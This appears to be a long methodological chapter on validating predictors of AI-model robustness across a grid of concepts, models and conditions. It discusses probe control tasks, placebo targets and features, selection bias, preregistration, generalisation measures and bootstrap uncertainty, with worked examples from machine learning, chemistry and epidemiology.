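Control targets test for different things depending on how they group examples. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. These probes predict whether an internal state from a chain of written reasoning will recover an answer when patched into the model. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising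 positions. A second, the within-position control, shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes at the main layers beat the within-position control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another, so they were using more than position.

Shuffling the example grid in the same way within each concept keeps the concept levels and removes everything else. A lookup scores just under 0.50 on random cells of the shuffled grid, so a predictor that scores 0.50 on the real grid may have learned only those levels.

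### Selectivity and its critics

Control targets come from earlier research on probes. A probe that identifies a word's part of speech with 97 per cent accuracy may be reading grammar from the activations, or it may have memorised each word's usual tag. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each distinct word a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags, and used it for every occurrence of the word. "Walk", for example, might be an adverb wherever it appeared. In the evaluation grid, a concept corresponds to a distinct word and a cell to an occurrence of that word.

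Selectivity is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones. The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real tags, % | Random tags, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network gained 0.1 points on the real tags and over 20 on the random ones, so its slightly higher accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer barely lowered accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly disables inputs or units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

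Selectivity also changed how ELMo's layers compared. Linear probes were 0.6 points less accurate on the second layer than on the first, but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from words being easier to recognise there. They also point out that accuracy on random tags can't exceed the share of test occurrences whose word appears in training, plus chance on the rest. If they had held out whole words, accuracy on random tags would have fallen to chance, as accuracy on the control target does for new concepts.

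Two papers soon disputed the practice of choosing probes by selectivity. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) observed that the best possible model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which looks up each known word and guesses the most common tag for the rest. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, and they asked why a probe should be penalised for memorising when it is part of knowing a language. In their view, the most accurate probe is always the right one because it gives the closest estimate of how much information the activations contain.

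Control functions change the input instead of the labels. They reduce each activation to the identity of its word, and the gain is the extra information in the full activation. English part-of-speech tags had 3.61 bits of uncertainty. Activations from BERT, an early language model, reduced this to 0.23 bits, while fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector whatever its context, reduced it to 0.39. Most of what looked like grammar was therefore available from the words alone. BERT gave a higher information estimate than fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested. The gain resembles a margin over an identity baseline.

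The objection is partly right for robustness predictors, since filling gaps depends on stored levels. But selectivity is a poor way to choose a predictor, even for new concepts. On random cells of the example grid, a linear predictor with the wording feature has a selectivity of 0.55 − 0.03 = 0.52, while a flexible predictor that can store every level might have −0.15. The flexible predictor could still transfer better if it also learned a richer relation. The score on held-out concepts determines which predictor to use, and the control target helps explain why a score on random cells was so high.

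Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, objected to measuring accuracy at all. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without context, their probe was 96.3 per cent accurate on random tags and 93.7 per cent accurate on real ones. They instead measured how many bits it would take to send the tags to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. The real tags took 163 kilobits and the random ones 267, so the real tags had a simpler relation to the activations.

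One of their two ways to calculate this length also suits a grid. It fits the probe to a small portion of the data, measures its error on the next portion, refits it to both, and continues until the data run out. A team could fit its predictor to 8, 16, 24 and then 32 concepts and record the error on the next 8 each time. If each concept has a random value, each new concept is as hard to predict as the last. If the features really are related to robustness, the error should fall as the number of concepts grows.

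*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity ranked probes in the wrong order. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper's other experiments supported the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that a control score reflects the probe alone, since the activations may make random tags easier to learn. Likewise, features that separate the 40 concepts cleanly will raise the control score under almost any algorithm.

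Researchers still use control tasks despite these objections. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) constructs them as Hewitt and Liang did. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) compute selectivity for 12 linguistic properties at 19 points in the training of two models. Some of the properties are continuous, so they subtract R² values instead of accuracies. For properties that depend on a pair of words, they give each distinct pair its own random value.

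The example grid needs the same change if a predictor might memorise pairings of concept and condition. The evaluator draws 200 random values, one per pairing, and repeats each across the six models. A predictor that stores every pairing explains nearly all the variance in these values, while an additive lookup explains only about 0.22 of it, because its 39 concept effects and 4 condition effects account for just 43 of the 199 degrees of freedom. One random value per concept would not have distinguished the two predictors.

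### Choosing a placebo target

A placebo target is a real outcome that the proposed cause should leave unchanged, so it can test a team's explanation of why its features work. Marc Lipsitch and colleagues described this method for epidemiologists in 2010, calling it negative controls. Control targets can't test such an explanation because they are random, and no feature has a genuine relation to a random target.

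*Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study of flu vaccination in older people that illustrates the use of a placebo target. Vaccinated people went to hospital less often during the flu season, but the association was virtually the same before the season, when there was little flu to prevent. It was therefore more likely that the vaccinated people were healthier to begin with than that the vaccine explained the difference. Hospital admission before the season is a good placebo target because general health affects it in much the same way as admission during the season, but protection against flu has little effect on it.

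Suppose a team finds that, across the 40 concepts, its wording feature has a correlation of 0.6 with the fall in score under paraphrase. The team attributes this to some behaviours depending on particular phrases and failing when those phrases change. A sceptic suspects that the feature merely picks out concepts with difficult test prompts, for which any disturbance would lower the score.

One possible placebo target is the fall in score after rounding the model's weights to lower precision, a common way of saving memory. The concepts, models, prompts and grader stay the same, and scores on difficult prompts will probably still fall, but no prompt is reworded. The correlation should be near zero if the team's explanation is right and close to 0.6 if the sceptic's is. With 40 concepts, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.3 in either direction, so a value of 0.2 would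 not rule out a moderate relation.

A predictor with a correlation of 0.6 on both targets could still be useful. If it forecasts both falls for new concepts, it may be a good measure of general fragility, and the team should abandon only the explanation about wording.

*Negative controls and how to use them*, a guide for epidemiologists, advises researchers to list the common causes that worry them, then look for outcomes that share those causes but have no causal link to the variable of interest. They should also decide in advance which direction of bias they expect. For the wording feature, the list might include prompt difficulty, grader errors, and scores near their floor or ceiling.

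A poorly chosen placebo target can mislead in either direction. Translation would be a bad choice here because it also changes the wording. The feature would probably predict the damage from translation, and the team might abandon a correct explanation. Reply time would also be a bad choice. The feature would probably fail to predict it, but prompt difficulty might fail too, so the result wouldn't rule out the sceptic's explanation.

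Noise in the placebo target can also produce false reassurance, because the measured correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the target's reliability. If only a tenth of the variance in the rounding falls is real, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as 0.6 × √0.1 = 0.19, well within the range of chance. The team should measure the placebo target's reliability and check that prompt difficulty predicts it, since otherwise a failure to predict the placebo target doesn't rule out difficulty as the explanation.

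*Negative controls*, a paper on the method's caveats, notes that two opposing biases can cancel and produce a null result. An association with the placebo target can also come from measurement error or missing data that didn't affect the main result. A failed placebo test can't identify the cause by itself, so it should prompt a search for it.

A team can also use placebo checks to decide whether to run the main test at all. *ICare-DT* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that forecasts the condition of intensive care patients and a separate module that predicts their response to treatment. The module recovered treatment effects in simulation but failed placebo checks that required no knowledge of the true effects, so Li and colleagues never scored it on real records. If they had seen a good score first, they might have been tempted to explain the failed checks away.

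### Random numbers in place of chemistry

Placebo features became prominent through a dispute in chemistry about a grid similar to those in this field. In *Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning*, Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues (2018) predicted the yield of a reaction that drug chemists use widely. A robot combined 15 starting materials, 4 ligands (molecules that tune the catalyst), 3 bases and 23 additives that might interfere with the reaction, for a total of 4,140 combinations. The dataset in a later study, *Deep Kernel learning for reaction outcome prediction and optimization*, has 3,955 reactions with yields.

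A random forest predicted each reaction's yield from 120 calculated properties of its ingredients, such as electric charges and vibration frequencies. When trained on 70 per cent of the reactions and tested on the rest, it reached an R² of 0.92, with a typical error of 7.8 percentage points of yield. When trained on reactions with 15 of the additives and tested on those with the other 8, it reached an R² of 0.83, with a typical error of 11.3 points.

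The first test hid random cells of a grid. Each additive belongs to 180 combinations, about 126 of which would be in the training set. An additive's properties are the same in every reaction, so they can identify it just as a name would. Identifying ingredients in this way may also explain why the forest, trained on only about 230 reactions, beat a linear regression trained on 70 per cent of the data. The 45 ingredients have only 42 free effects between them, counting the overall mean, so 230 reactions are enough for a rough estimate of each ingredient's level.

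Kangway Chuang and Michael Keiser trained the same algorithm on random numbers instead of chemical properties, and it predicted yields almost as well, according to Chemistry World. *Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning”*, their published reply to the study, concludes that the study's design couldn't distinguish a model trained on chemistry from one trained on random values, in either retrospective or prospective tests.

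A near tie is unsurprising on random cells, where a barcode identifies an ingredient as well as its name does. A near tie could also occur in the test on new additives, even though a new additive's barcode contains no information about it, because the starting material, ligand and base in every test reaction also appeared in the training data. If the additives, their interactions with the other ingredients, and noise together caused no more than 17 per cent of the variance in yield, a lookup of the other three ingredients could reach 0.83 while ignoring the additive.

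In UCSF's *Training computers to think more like scientists* (2019), Keiser explains that chemical features may well affect the outcome, and that the control showed only that the original study had failed to prove it. *Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning* makes the general case for such controls, warning that algorithms readily exploit confounding variables and experimental artefacts instead of relevant patterns.

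Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues, in *Response to Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning”*, found that the model with chemical features made significantly better out-of-sample predictions than the models with random features, which they call nongeneralizable. Out-of-sample prediction is the right kind of test, because random numbers carry no information about an ingredient that wasn't in the training data. The result supports the claim that the chemical features help with unfamiliar molecules, but it doesn't show that the 0.92 measured chemical knowledge. The critics were right that the original tests couldn't show that either.

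The dispute also affects how to interpret the forest. Ahneman and colleagues ranked the properties by how much the error rose when they shuffled each one and retrained. Four of the top five described the additive, which led them to suspect that some additives react with the palladium catalyst. A barcode that identified the harmful additives could have ranked just as high, so the ranking is weak evidence for that mechanism. Their laboratory follow-up is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the forest learned. They mixed two additives with a palladium compound, and the one they suspected reacted within an hour while the other didn't, although two additives are a small sample.

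### Building placebo features for a grid

For the example grid, the evaluator assigns each of the 40 concepts, 6 models and 5 conditions a random vector of the same length as its real feature vector, keeps that vector fixed across all cells, and retrains the same algorithm with the same tuning. If the vectors were redrawn for each cell, they couldn't identify the concept, model or condition. A predictor that relies on memorising would then fail with them, and the real features would look much better than they are. Shuffling individual scores is the same mistake.

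If the algorithm is flexible enough, placebo features made of random vectors give an R² near 0.85 on random cells. On new concepts they can do worse than the identity baseline, which has an R² of 0.35, because the algorithm may treat a new concept as similar to whichever training concept has the closest random vector. Copying an arbitrary concept gives an R² of −0.30 (see the previous section). A predictor with real features and an R² of 0.10 would beat that placebo by 0.40 but still do worse than the identity baseline. The placebo comparison is most useful on random cells, and on new concepts the team needs the identity baseline too.

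Random vectors may also look nothing like real features. An alternative is to shuffle the real vectors, for example by giving refusal's whole feature vector to toxicity. This produces the same pairs of features and scores as shuffling whole rows of scores, so the permutation test above already includes it.

Li and colleagues ran a similar control on a model that forecasts whether a patient's vital sign will cross a threshold and updates the forecast every hour. To check that the updates used the patient's own data, they replaced the new hours of data with those of another patient who had been in a similar state. The real data gave better forecasts in all 12 settings, by 0.111 to 0.185 in AUROC. But the patient's last measured value, used without any model, also beat the other patient's last value, by 0.115 to 0.188. The patient's own data therefore mattered, though the last reading might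 account for the whole advantage.

Their other control fed placebo features to a predictor that had already been trained. They froze the new hours at earlier values and marked them as unmeasured, which should have added no information and done no harm. But the forecasts were 0.006 to 0.036 worse than those made from the earlier hours alone, because the training data contained no such records. Retraining the predictor on the placebo features avoids this problem.

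### Placebos that can't fail and placebos that don't match

Some placebo checks pass regardless of the data. The *CleanScore* method estimates whether a model does better on the published wording of a benchmark question than on new versions, which might mean that the model saw the published wording in training. For each question, the method subtracts the average score on the new versions from the score on the original. For the placebo check, Opoku and Banahene take questions that were never public and treat a randomly chosen version of each as the original.

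Averaged over every choice of pretend original, the difference is always zero. For example, if a model gets one of three versions right, the possible differences are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. In general, each version's score is added once, when that version is the pretend original, and subtracted once in total, as part of the averages for the other choices. Opoku and Banahene confirmed this on 500 random sets of outcomes and found no deviation from zero beyond rounding error. They state that the check covers the code, the scoring and the handling of versions, but doesn't show that a published question is interchangeable with a rewritten one.

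To address that question they use a private control bank, a set of unpublished questions that they rewrite by the same procedure. The bank estimates how much rewriting alone changes a score. Since rewriting may affect the benchmark's questions differently, they allow the two effects to differ by up to a stated amount, ρ. If the interval for the published benchmark's difference is L to U, and the control bank's is l to u, then

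range for the effect of exposure = (L − u − ρ) to (U − l + ρ)

Suppose the benchmark's difference is 2 to 8 points and the control bank's is −1 to 3. With ρ = 0 the range is −1 to 9 points, and with ρ = 2 it is −3 to 11. Reporting the range for several values of ρ lets readers judge how close the match would have to be. A team whose placebo target only roughly matches its real target could do the same.

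Opoku and Banahene also ran a positive control, which means they deliberately introduced the fault they were looking for. After they trained four models on published questions, accuracy rose by 25 points on the published wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. Their method measures only the difference, about 6 points, so it misses an estimated 76 per cent of the effect (95 per cent interval 50 to 113). A null result from such an audit is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the benchmark. Evaluators of robustness predictors can also introduce a fault, for example by adding each test concept's average score to the predictor's features, and then check that the results of their controls change.

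A placebo estimate can also be too uncertain to use as a correction. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) trained probes to distinguish benchmark questions that a model might have seen from reference questions that it probably hadn't. The probes can succeed because the two sets differ in topic or style, and this advantage may vary from layer to layer. Braun therefore used a placebo baseline, matched to the real comparison in overall level, to estimate how the advantage varied across layers, and then subtracted that estimate.

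The correction worked in simulations, where the text feature used for matching was also the one that made the questions differ. In real text, that feature is only a proxy. When Braun re-estimated the baseline with different random splits, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation test used to judge the result. If the two sources of variation are independent, the total standard deviation is 1.6 to 1.9 times that of the permutation test. When Braun included this variation, the p-value of the study's one significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

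Braun declined to give a verdict on one comparison of questions split by date, because the two sets weren't interchangeable even without contamination. The placebo baseline in that comparison varied by up to 29.1 accuracy points across layers. Across six audits, the correction was generally largest where the two sets of text differed most, which is also where a good match is hardest to find.

Placebo features on the example grid have a milder version of this problem. A single set of random vectors may line up with the concept levels by chance, so the evaluator should draw many sets and subtract their average score. This averages out chance alignment, but it can't fix a placebo target that shares the wrong causes.

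### Which control finds which fault

The table assumes that the evaluator reruns the whole pipeline, including preprocessing and tuning, for each control.

| Fault | Control that detects it | Controls that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor can store each concept's level | One random value per concept, scored on random cells and on new concepts | Shuffling single cells |
| The predictor can store each pairing of concept and condition | One random value per pairing, scored on random cells and on hidden pairings | One random value per concept |
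| The features only identify the concepts | Random vectors fixed for each name | Fresh random numbers in each cell |
| A worthless concept feature looks significant | A permutation test that moves whole concepts | A permutation test that moves single cells |
| Test scores leak in through base rates | Control values inserted before preprocessing, scored on new concepts | Control values inserted after preprocessing, and placebo features that replace the base rates |
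| The features predict robustness for a different reason from the one claimed | A placebo target that shares the suspected nuisance but not the claimed cause | Control targets and placebo features |
| The code treats the original and rewritten versions differently | Random reassignment of the original's role | Control targets inserted after scoring |
| Rewriting changes the difficulty of a question | Unpublished questions rewritten by the same procedure | Random reassignment of the original's role |
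| A test concept has a synonym in the training set | Comparing definitions and prompts | Control targets and placebo features that give the synonyms unrelated values |
| The control is too noisy or too narrow to detect the fault | A planted fault of known size | Any placebo that has only ever passed |

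## Choosing among predictors and estimating the error

A team that tries fifty predictors and keeps the best may report a useless one, even if it holds out whole concepts, beats the identity baseline and passes its placebo checks. Proper cross-validation fits each predictor without the concepts it is tested on, but when the team picks the highest of the fifty scores, it fits its choice to the same 40 concepts that produced them.

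### The best of fifty useless predictors

If a candidate predictor is a single feature of concepts that is unrelated to robustness, its correlation with the concept averages across 40 concepts varies by chance around 0, with a standard deviation of 0.16. With 50 independent candidates of this kind, a normal distribution would put the largest correlation 2.25 standard deviations above the mean on average, or at 0.36. Correlations have slightly thinner tails, so the average is closer to 0.35.

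| Useless predictors tried | Best correlation expected, 40 concepts | Best correlation expected, 400 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.16 |

If the fit also chooses the sign of each relation, the best of 50 features has an expected strength of 0.39. About 92 per cent of such searches will find at least one feature that is significant at the 5 per cent level. Under cross-validation, the best feature will appear to beat the identity baseline by roughly 0.05, a quarter of the wording feature's real margin.

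Trying fifty variants of one predictor inflates the best score less than trying fifty unrelated predictors, because the variants resemble each other. But teams usually try more variants than they count, since every change to the feature set, the threshold or the list of excluded models is another attempt. Selection also inflates the scores of good predictors, because a predictor with a true correlation of 0.3 is most likely to be selected when chance has raised its measured correlation above 0.3.

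### Choosing inside the folds

The first remedy is nested selection, which uses the nested cross-validation described earlier to choose among all 50 candidates, not just to tune one. If all 50 are useless, the winner came first on the 32 training concepts by luck and has no advantage on the 8 hidden ones, so its margin there averages about zero. With five outer folds and four inner ones, this takes 5 × 4 × 50 = 1,000 fits.

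*RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026) presents software that runs feature selection and tuning this way. It cites work by Vabalas and colleagues on small classification datasets, where ordinary cross-validation inflated accuracy more as the number of settings grew. Nested cross-validation removed the inflation but gave more variable estimates. The problem was worst with sample sizes in the low hundreds, and a grid of 40 concepts is even smaller.

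A nested cross-validation score measures the whole procedure of trying 50 candidates and keeping the best, since each fold may pick a different one. Barnard's software checks how consistent the choice is with stability selection, which refits a model on many resamples of the training data and keeps the features that rank above the median in at least 70 per cent of them. This discards features whose importance depends on a few cases. It gives less protection against a chance correlation across all 40 concepts, because every resample draws on the same 40. A useless feature that has a correlation of 0.35 across them will still correlate positively in nearly every resample.

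Nested selection accounts only for choices the script makes. If a person runs the nested procedure on ten designs and reports the best one, the reported error again tends to be too low.

### Sealed concepts and limited submissions

A sealed test set also keeps human choices from biasing the error estimate. The team measures some extra concepts, hides the scores from everyone until the predictor is final, and then uses them once to test it. If a disappointing result leads the team to revise the predictor, those concepts become training data and the next test needs new ones.

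The sealed set also has to be large enough to distinguish a useful feature from a useless one. The wording feature explains 40 per cent of the concept variance, so its true correlation is 0.63. If we measured that same correlation on 8 sealed concepts, the 95 per cent interval would run from −0.13 to 0.92, which doesn't rule out a useless feature. With 40 sealed concepts, the interval would be 0.40 to 0.79.

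Public benchmarks have many users, so their organisers can't open a sealed set only once. They can keep the outcomes private and limit how often each team submits. With five submissions, a team with only useless predictors can expect a best correlation of 0.19. But with fifty such teams, the top correlation on the leaderboard will still be about 0.35, even if each team submits only once. Organisers can address this by using a second sealed set only for the final ranking.

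### Predictions registered before the data exist

Registration is the strongest safeguard. The team records its predictions, test and threshold for success in a dated public file before anyone has measured the outcomes, so the outcomes can't have influenced these choices, even by accident. The file also lists which models and concepts count, so readers can tell if the team later drops the awkward ones.

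In a small project on toy language models, a researcher tested the theory that such models store only what they need to predict the next token. The theory implied that a model continuing a path through a maze would not have the starting cell in its internal state late in the path. The researcher registered a limit in advance: a probe for the starting cell should be at most 0.10 more accurate on the trained model than on an untrained one. The difference was 0.152. Because the trained model's probe was only 20 per cent accurate, the researcher could easily have called the trace of the starting cell negligible and kept the theory if there had been no limit.

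The researcher instead weakened the theory, allowing that models also carry forward information from fixed positions in the input, and registered two predictions about web server logs. One succeeded, but the other, that a running count of large responses would be absent, failed with a difference of 0.29 against the same limit of 0.10. A later check for whether position in the log explained the result reduced the difference only to 0.22.

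*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) is a closer parallel to a robustness benchmark. It audits a predictor that uses the first steps of a coding agent's run to forecast whether the run will succeed, so that an evaluator can stop early. Cao tested whether the predictor's confidence was wrong by different amounts for different unfamiliar agents. For each of the 45 pairs of 10 agents, Cao trained one predictor on the other eight and applied it to both. Cao required in advance that the typical difference within a pair be at least 0.05, with a lower bound above 0.03.

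The median difference was 0.018 for forecasts of success. For forecasts of failure it was 0.0385, with a lower bound of 0.0318. The second result met one condition but not the other, so choosing a slightly lower threshold afterwards would have made it count as a finding. Cao reported that the broad claim had failed.

He did find two large errors for particular agents. The predictor was overconfident by about 0.14 when it forecast success for gpt-5-mini and about 0.11 when it forecast failure for Claude Opus 4.6. He fixed the criteria for the follow-up tests in advance, but he picked these two cases out of 20 because their errors were large, and the follow-up used the same runs. On a second benchmark, there were no forecasts to check for the first case, and the second didn't meet the criterion. The errors may well be real on the first benchmark, but nobody has confirmed them on fresh data.

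### What happened to generalisation measures

Researchers who study why neural networks generalise faced these problems earlier. A generalisation measure is a number computed from a trained network that should rise with the gap between the network's training error and its error on new data. Some measures come from mathematical bounds, and others are informal, such as the overall size of the weights.

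In 2019, Jiang and colleagues compared many of these measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied training choices such as depth and learning rate, checked whether each measure ranked the resulting networks correctly, and averaged the rank correlations over the settings.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected to the averaging in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020). They argued that a theory meant to explain generalisation should work throughout the range it covers, and that an average can hide settings where it always fails. For example, a measure that is right in 95 per cent of comparisons under four conditions and wrong in every comparison under a fifth still averages 76 per cent.

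Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks. The two networks in a pair differed in one setting, such as having three layers instead of two, and the measure had to predict which had the larger gap. For each such difference, a measure's error rate is the share of pairs it gets wrong. They judged each measure by its highest error rate, which was 100 per cent for all 24.

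The breakdown by setting was more informative than the worst score. Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would shrink the gap, but some based on the size of the weights predicted the opposite for shallow, narrow networks. One of the better measures did well when the depth rose from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five. Nearly all of its failures on depth were on CIFAR-10, one of the two image datasets. A researcher could use the measure within those limits or investigate how CIFAR-10 differs.

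The worst case is chosen because its measured error is highest, so noise makes it look worse than it is. Suppose a predictor has a true error rate of 20 per cent in each of 100 settings, and each setting has 10 independent comparisons. There is a 96 per cent chance that it will get at least half the comparisons wrong in at least one setting. To deal with this, Dziugaite and colleagues discarded settings in which the difference between the networks was too small to separate from noise. Of 4,000 comparisons between widths, only 328 remained. They also reported the error rate that each measure did not exceed in 90 per cent of settings. A robustness benchmark could do the same, and report a score for each condition and model alongside the average.

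The 2020 competition Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning used hidden tasks to address selection. Entrants submitted code that computed a measure, and the organisers ran it on networks the entrants couldn't inspect. Hidden tasks make it hard to tune a measure to the test, but a pooled score can still hide reversals. According to Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney found in their post-mortem on the contest that the relation between a network's weights and its quality could change sign from one architecture to another.

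Later work has moved from ordinary generalisation to accuracy on shifted data. Bae and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark by Yu and colleagues that tested ten predictors of this accuracy on 1,444 vision models. All ten require running the model on data. Bae and colleagues try to predict accuracy from the weights alone.

### A separate statistic for each group of models

They started from the reversal that Martin and Mahoney reported. If the sign of a relation depends on the architecture, pooling all architectures will cancel the relation out. They therefore sorted 116 models into 15 groups by architecture, training method and often type of data. One group contains GPT-style text models, and another contains protein models trained to fill in hidden parts of a sequence.

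The statistics are spectral, meaning they describe how strongly a layer's weight matrix stretches its input in different directions. Some measure whether the stretching is concentrated in a few directions or spread over many. For each group, Bae and colleagues chose one statistic and a sign, and correlated it with the fall in accuracy under one change of data. The best single statistic for all 116 models had a rank correlation of 0.245 in absolute value. When they chose a statistic separately for each group, the average correlation was 0.824.

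Bae and colleagues call the second figure a leave-one-out correlation. In each group, they removed one model, correlated the statistic with the accuracy drop across the remaining models, repeated this for every model and took the median. This shows that the correlation doesn't depend on a single model. But they never predicted the removed model's accuracy drop, and they had already used that model to choose the statistic and its sign. They acknowledge that their p-values don't correct for this choice. The chosen statistics put 92 per cent of model pairs in the right order, a result they also describe as in-sample.

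Chance alone can produce high correlations in groups this small. If a researcher tests ten independent statistics with no predictive value on five models, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one will have a rank correlation of 0.8 or stronger, positive or negative. The table compares the reported averages with those the researcher would get by keeping the best of ten such statistics in each group.

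| Models grouped by | Groups | Reported average | Expected from ten useless statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.245 | 0.17 |
| Training method | 4 | 0.478 | 0.37 |
| Architecture | 8 | 0.745 | 0.59 |
| Both | 15 | 0.824 | 0.71 |

The last column uses the group sizes in the study and assumes that its architecture grouping puts both versions of Mamba together. Smaller groups make a steady rise like the one in the reported column likely even if neither architecture nor training method matters, though Bae and colleagues present the rise as evidence that both do. The study's real statistics overlap, so the true chance figures are somewhat lower, and the reported values are higher than chance at every level. Some of the relation is therefore probably real, but much less than 0.824 suggests.

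The choice of models adds further uncertainty. Bae and colleagues excluded DistilBERT, two small protein models and a genomic model because these models broke the pattern in their groups. They also left out a whole group of five genomic models because its correlation of 0.70 wasn't significant. Even one exclusion can change the result a lot. If seven of eight models are in perfect order and the eighth is at the wrong end of the ranking, removing it raises the rank correlation from 0.33 to 1.

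The chosen statistics don't look stable either. A chart of failure modes in the same paper, which may come from an earlier stage of the analysis, lists a best statistic for 12 of the 15 groups. Only one of the 12 matches the main results in both statistic and sign.

Parameter count is a useful comparison because nobody had to select it. It averages 0.686 across the 15 groups, whereas a single uninformative statistic would average about 0.33, and it ties with or beats the chosen statistic in six groups. In the group of five RWKV models, which differ mainly in size, parameter count and five of the nine other statistics all rank the models perfectly, so we can't tell from that group whether size or the shape of the weights matters.

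The strongest evidence could come from predictions that Bae and colleagues logged before testing new models. They count three successes out of three. For a pair of genomic models, they correctly predicted that the larger would be more robust, which a guess would get right half the time. For a pair of protein models called AMPLIFY, they had logged the larger one as fragile, but it turned out to be the most robust in the combined set. They still count this as a success because the sign they registered for the group orders the two models correctly.

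The third test covered 11 models of brain recordings and gave a correlation of 0.822 in the predicted direction, which is much better evidence than a single pair. However, the 11 don't include LUNA-base, which the paper discusses as an exception because it contradicted the prediction.

Bae and colleagues also tried to reduce the accuracy drop directly by compressing the features of 22 text models. This cut the drop by 24 per cent and kept 87.5 per cent of the original accuracy, which may not be an improvement. A model that falls from 80 to 50 per cent would fall from 70 to about 47 after compression, so it would be less accurate on both datasets. They acknowledge that they haven't ruled out lower original accuracy as the reason for the smaller drop.

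A nested version of the study would take little extra work, because the weights and outcomes already exist. For each group, the researcher would remove a model, choose the statistic and sign using the rest, and predict whether the removed model is more or less robust than each of the others. Removing whole families would be a stricter test, but the study's largest group, the 16 GPT-style text models, contains only three: Pythia (ten sizes), GPT-2 (four) and GPT-Neo (two).

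### How many independent results a grid contains

Cells in the grid resemble one another when they share a concept, model or condition, as well as when their models are related. The 1,200 cells in the example grid therefore carry less information than 1,200 independent results would, which makes estimates based on them more uncertain.

Take concepts first and ignore the model and condition effects. Concepts account for half of the variance, so two cells with the same concept correlate at 0.5. The design effect is the factor by which such clustering multiplies the variance of an average:

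design effect = 1 + (cells per concept − 1) × correlation = 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5

The 1,200 cells therefore estimate the grid's mean about as well as 1,200 / 15.5 = 77 independent ones. If the claim extends to new models and conditions, their effects add much more uncertainty, because the grid has so few of each:

variance of the mean = 50/40 + 20/6 + 15/5 + 15/1,200 = 7.6

| What the claim generalises over | Standard error of the mean, in points | Equivalent independent cells |
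|---|---|---|
| Cells treated as unrelated | 0.29 | 1,200 |
| Concepts | 1.14 | 77 |
| Concepts and models | 2.14 | 22 |
| Concepts, models and conditions | 2.76 | 13 |

The example claim was about new behaviours on the same six models and five conditions, so the second row applies. A team that wanted its claim to cover next year's models would need the third row.

A feature of concepts has a sample size of 40, as in the permutation test. Testing six more models would double the number of cells and make each concept's average slightly more precise, but the sample size would still be 40. A feature of models has a sample size of six, so a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

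A team comparing two predictors should likewise average the difference in their errors within each concept, then work with the 40 averages. Suppose the new predictor's error is 1 point smaller on average, and the 40 averages have a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard error is 4/√40 = 0.63, and the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.3 to 2.3, so the new predictor might be no better. If the team treated the 1,200 cells as unrelated, with a standard deviation of 5 points, it would get a standard error of 0.14 and conclude that the new predictor was clearly better. Even the interval from the 40 averages is probably a little too narrow, because the cross-validation folds share most of their training data.

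### Resampling concepts and models

The bootstrap handles missing cells and scores that aren't averages more easily than standard-error formulas do. To allow for variation between concepts, the evaluator draws 40 concepts at random with replacement, takes all 30 cells of each, recalculates the score, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of these scores form the interval. Drawing individual cells instead of whole concepts would repeat the mistake in the table's first row.

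If the claim covers new models too, the evaluator needs to resample both axes. Art Owen's pigeonhole bootstrap draws concepts and models separately, then fills in the grid from the two draws. If sycophancy comes up twice and model B three times, each of model B's sycophancy cells counts six times. The method counts the residual variance about three times, which makes the interval slightly too wide. This hardly matters in the example grid, because the residuals contribute little to the uncertainty of the mean.

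Having only six models is a bigger problem. A bootstrap sample of six models, drawn with replacement, contains about four different models on average, and the bootstrap understates the variance due to models by about a sixth. The bootstrap is even less reliable with five conditions. A team with so few models or conditions should report the result for each one and limit its claim to those it tested.

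Refitting the predictor on each resample can leak test data into training, because a concept drawn twice may end up in both the training and the test fold. The evaluator should either keep all copies of a concept in the same fold, or keep the original held-out predictions and resample only their errors. The second option is faster but leaves out the uncertainty from fitting the predictor.

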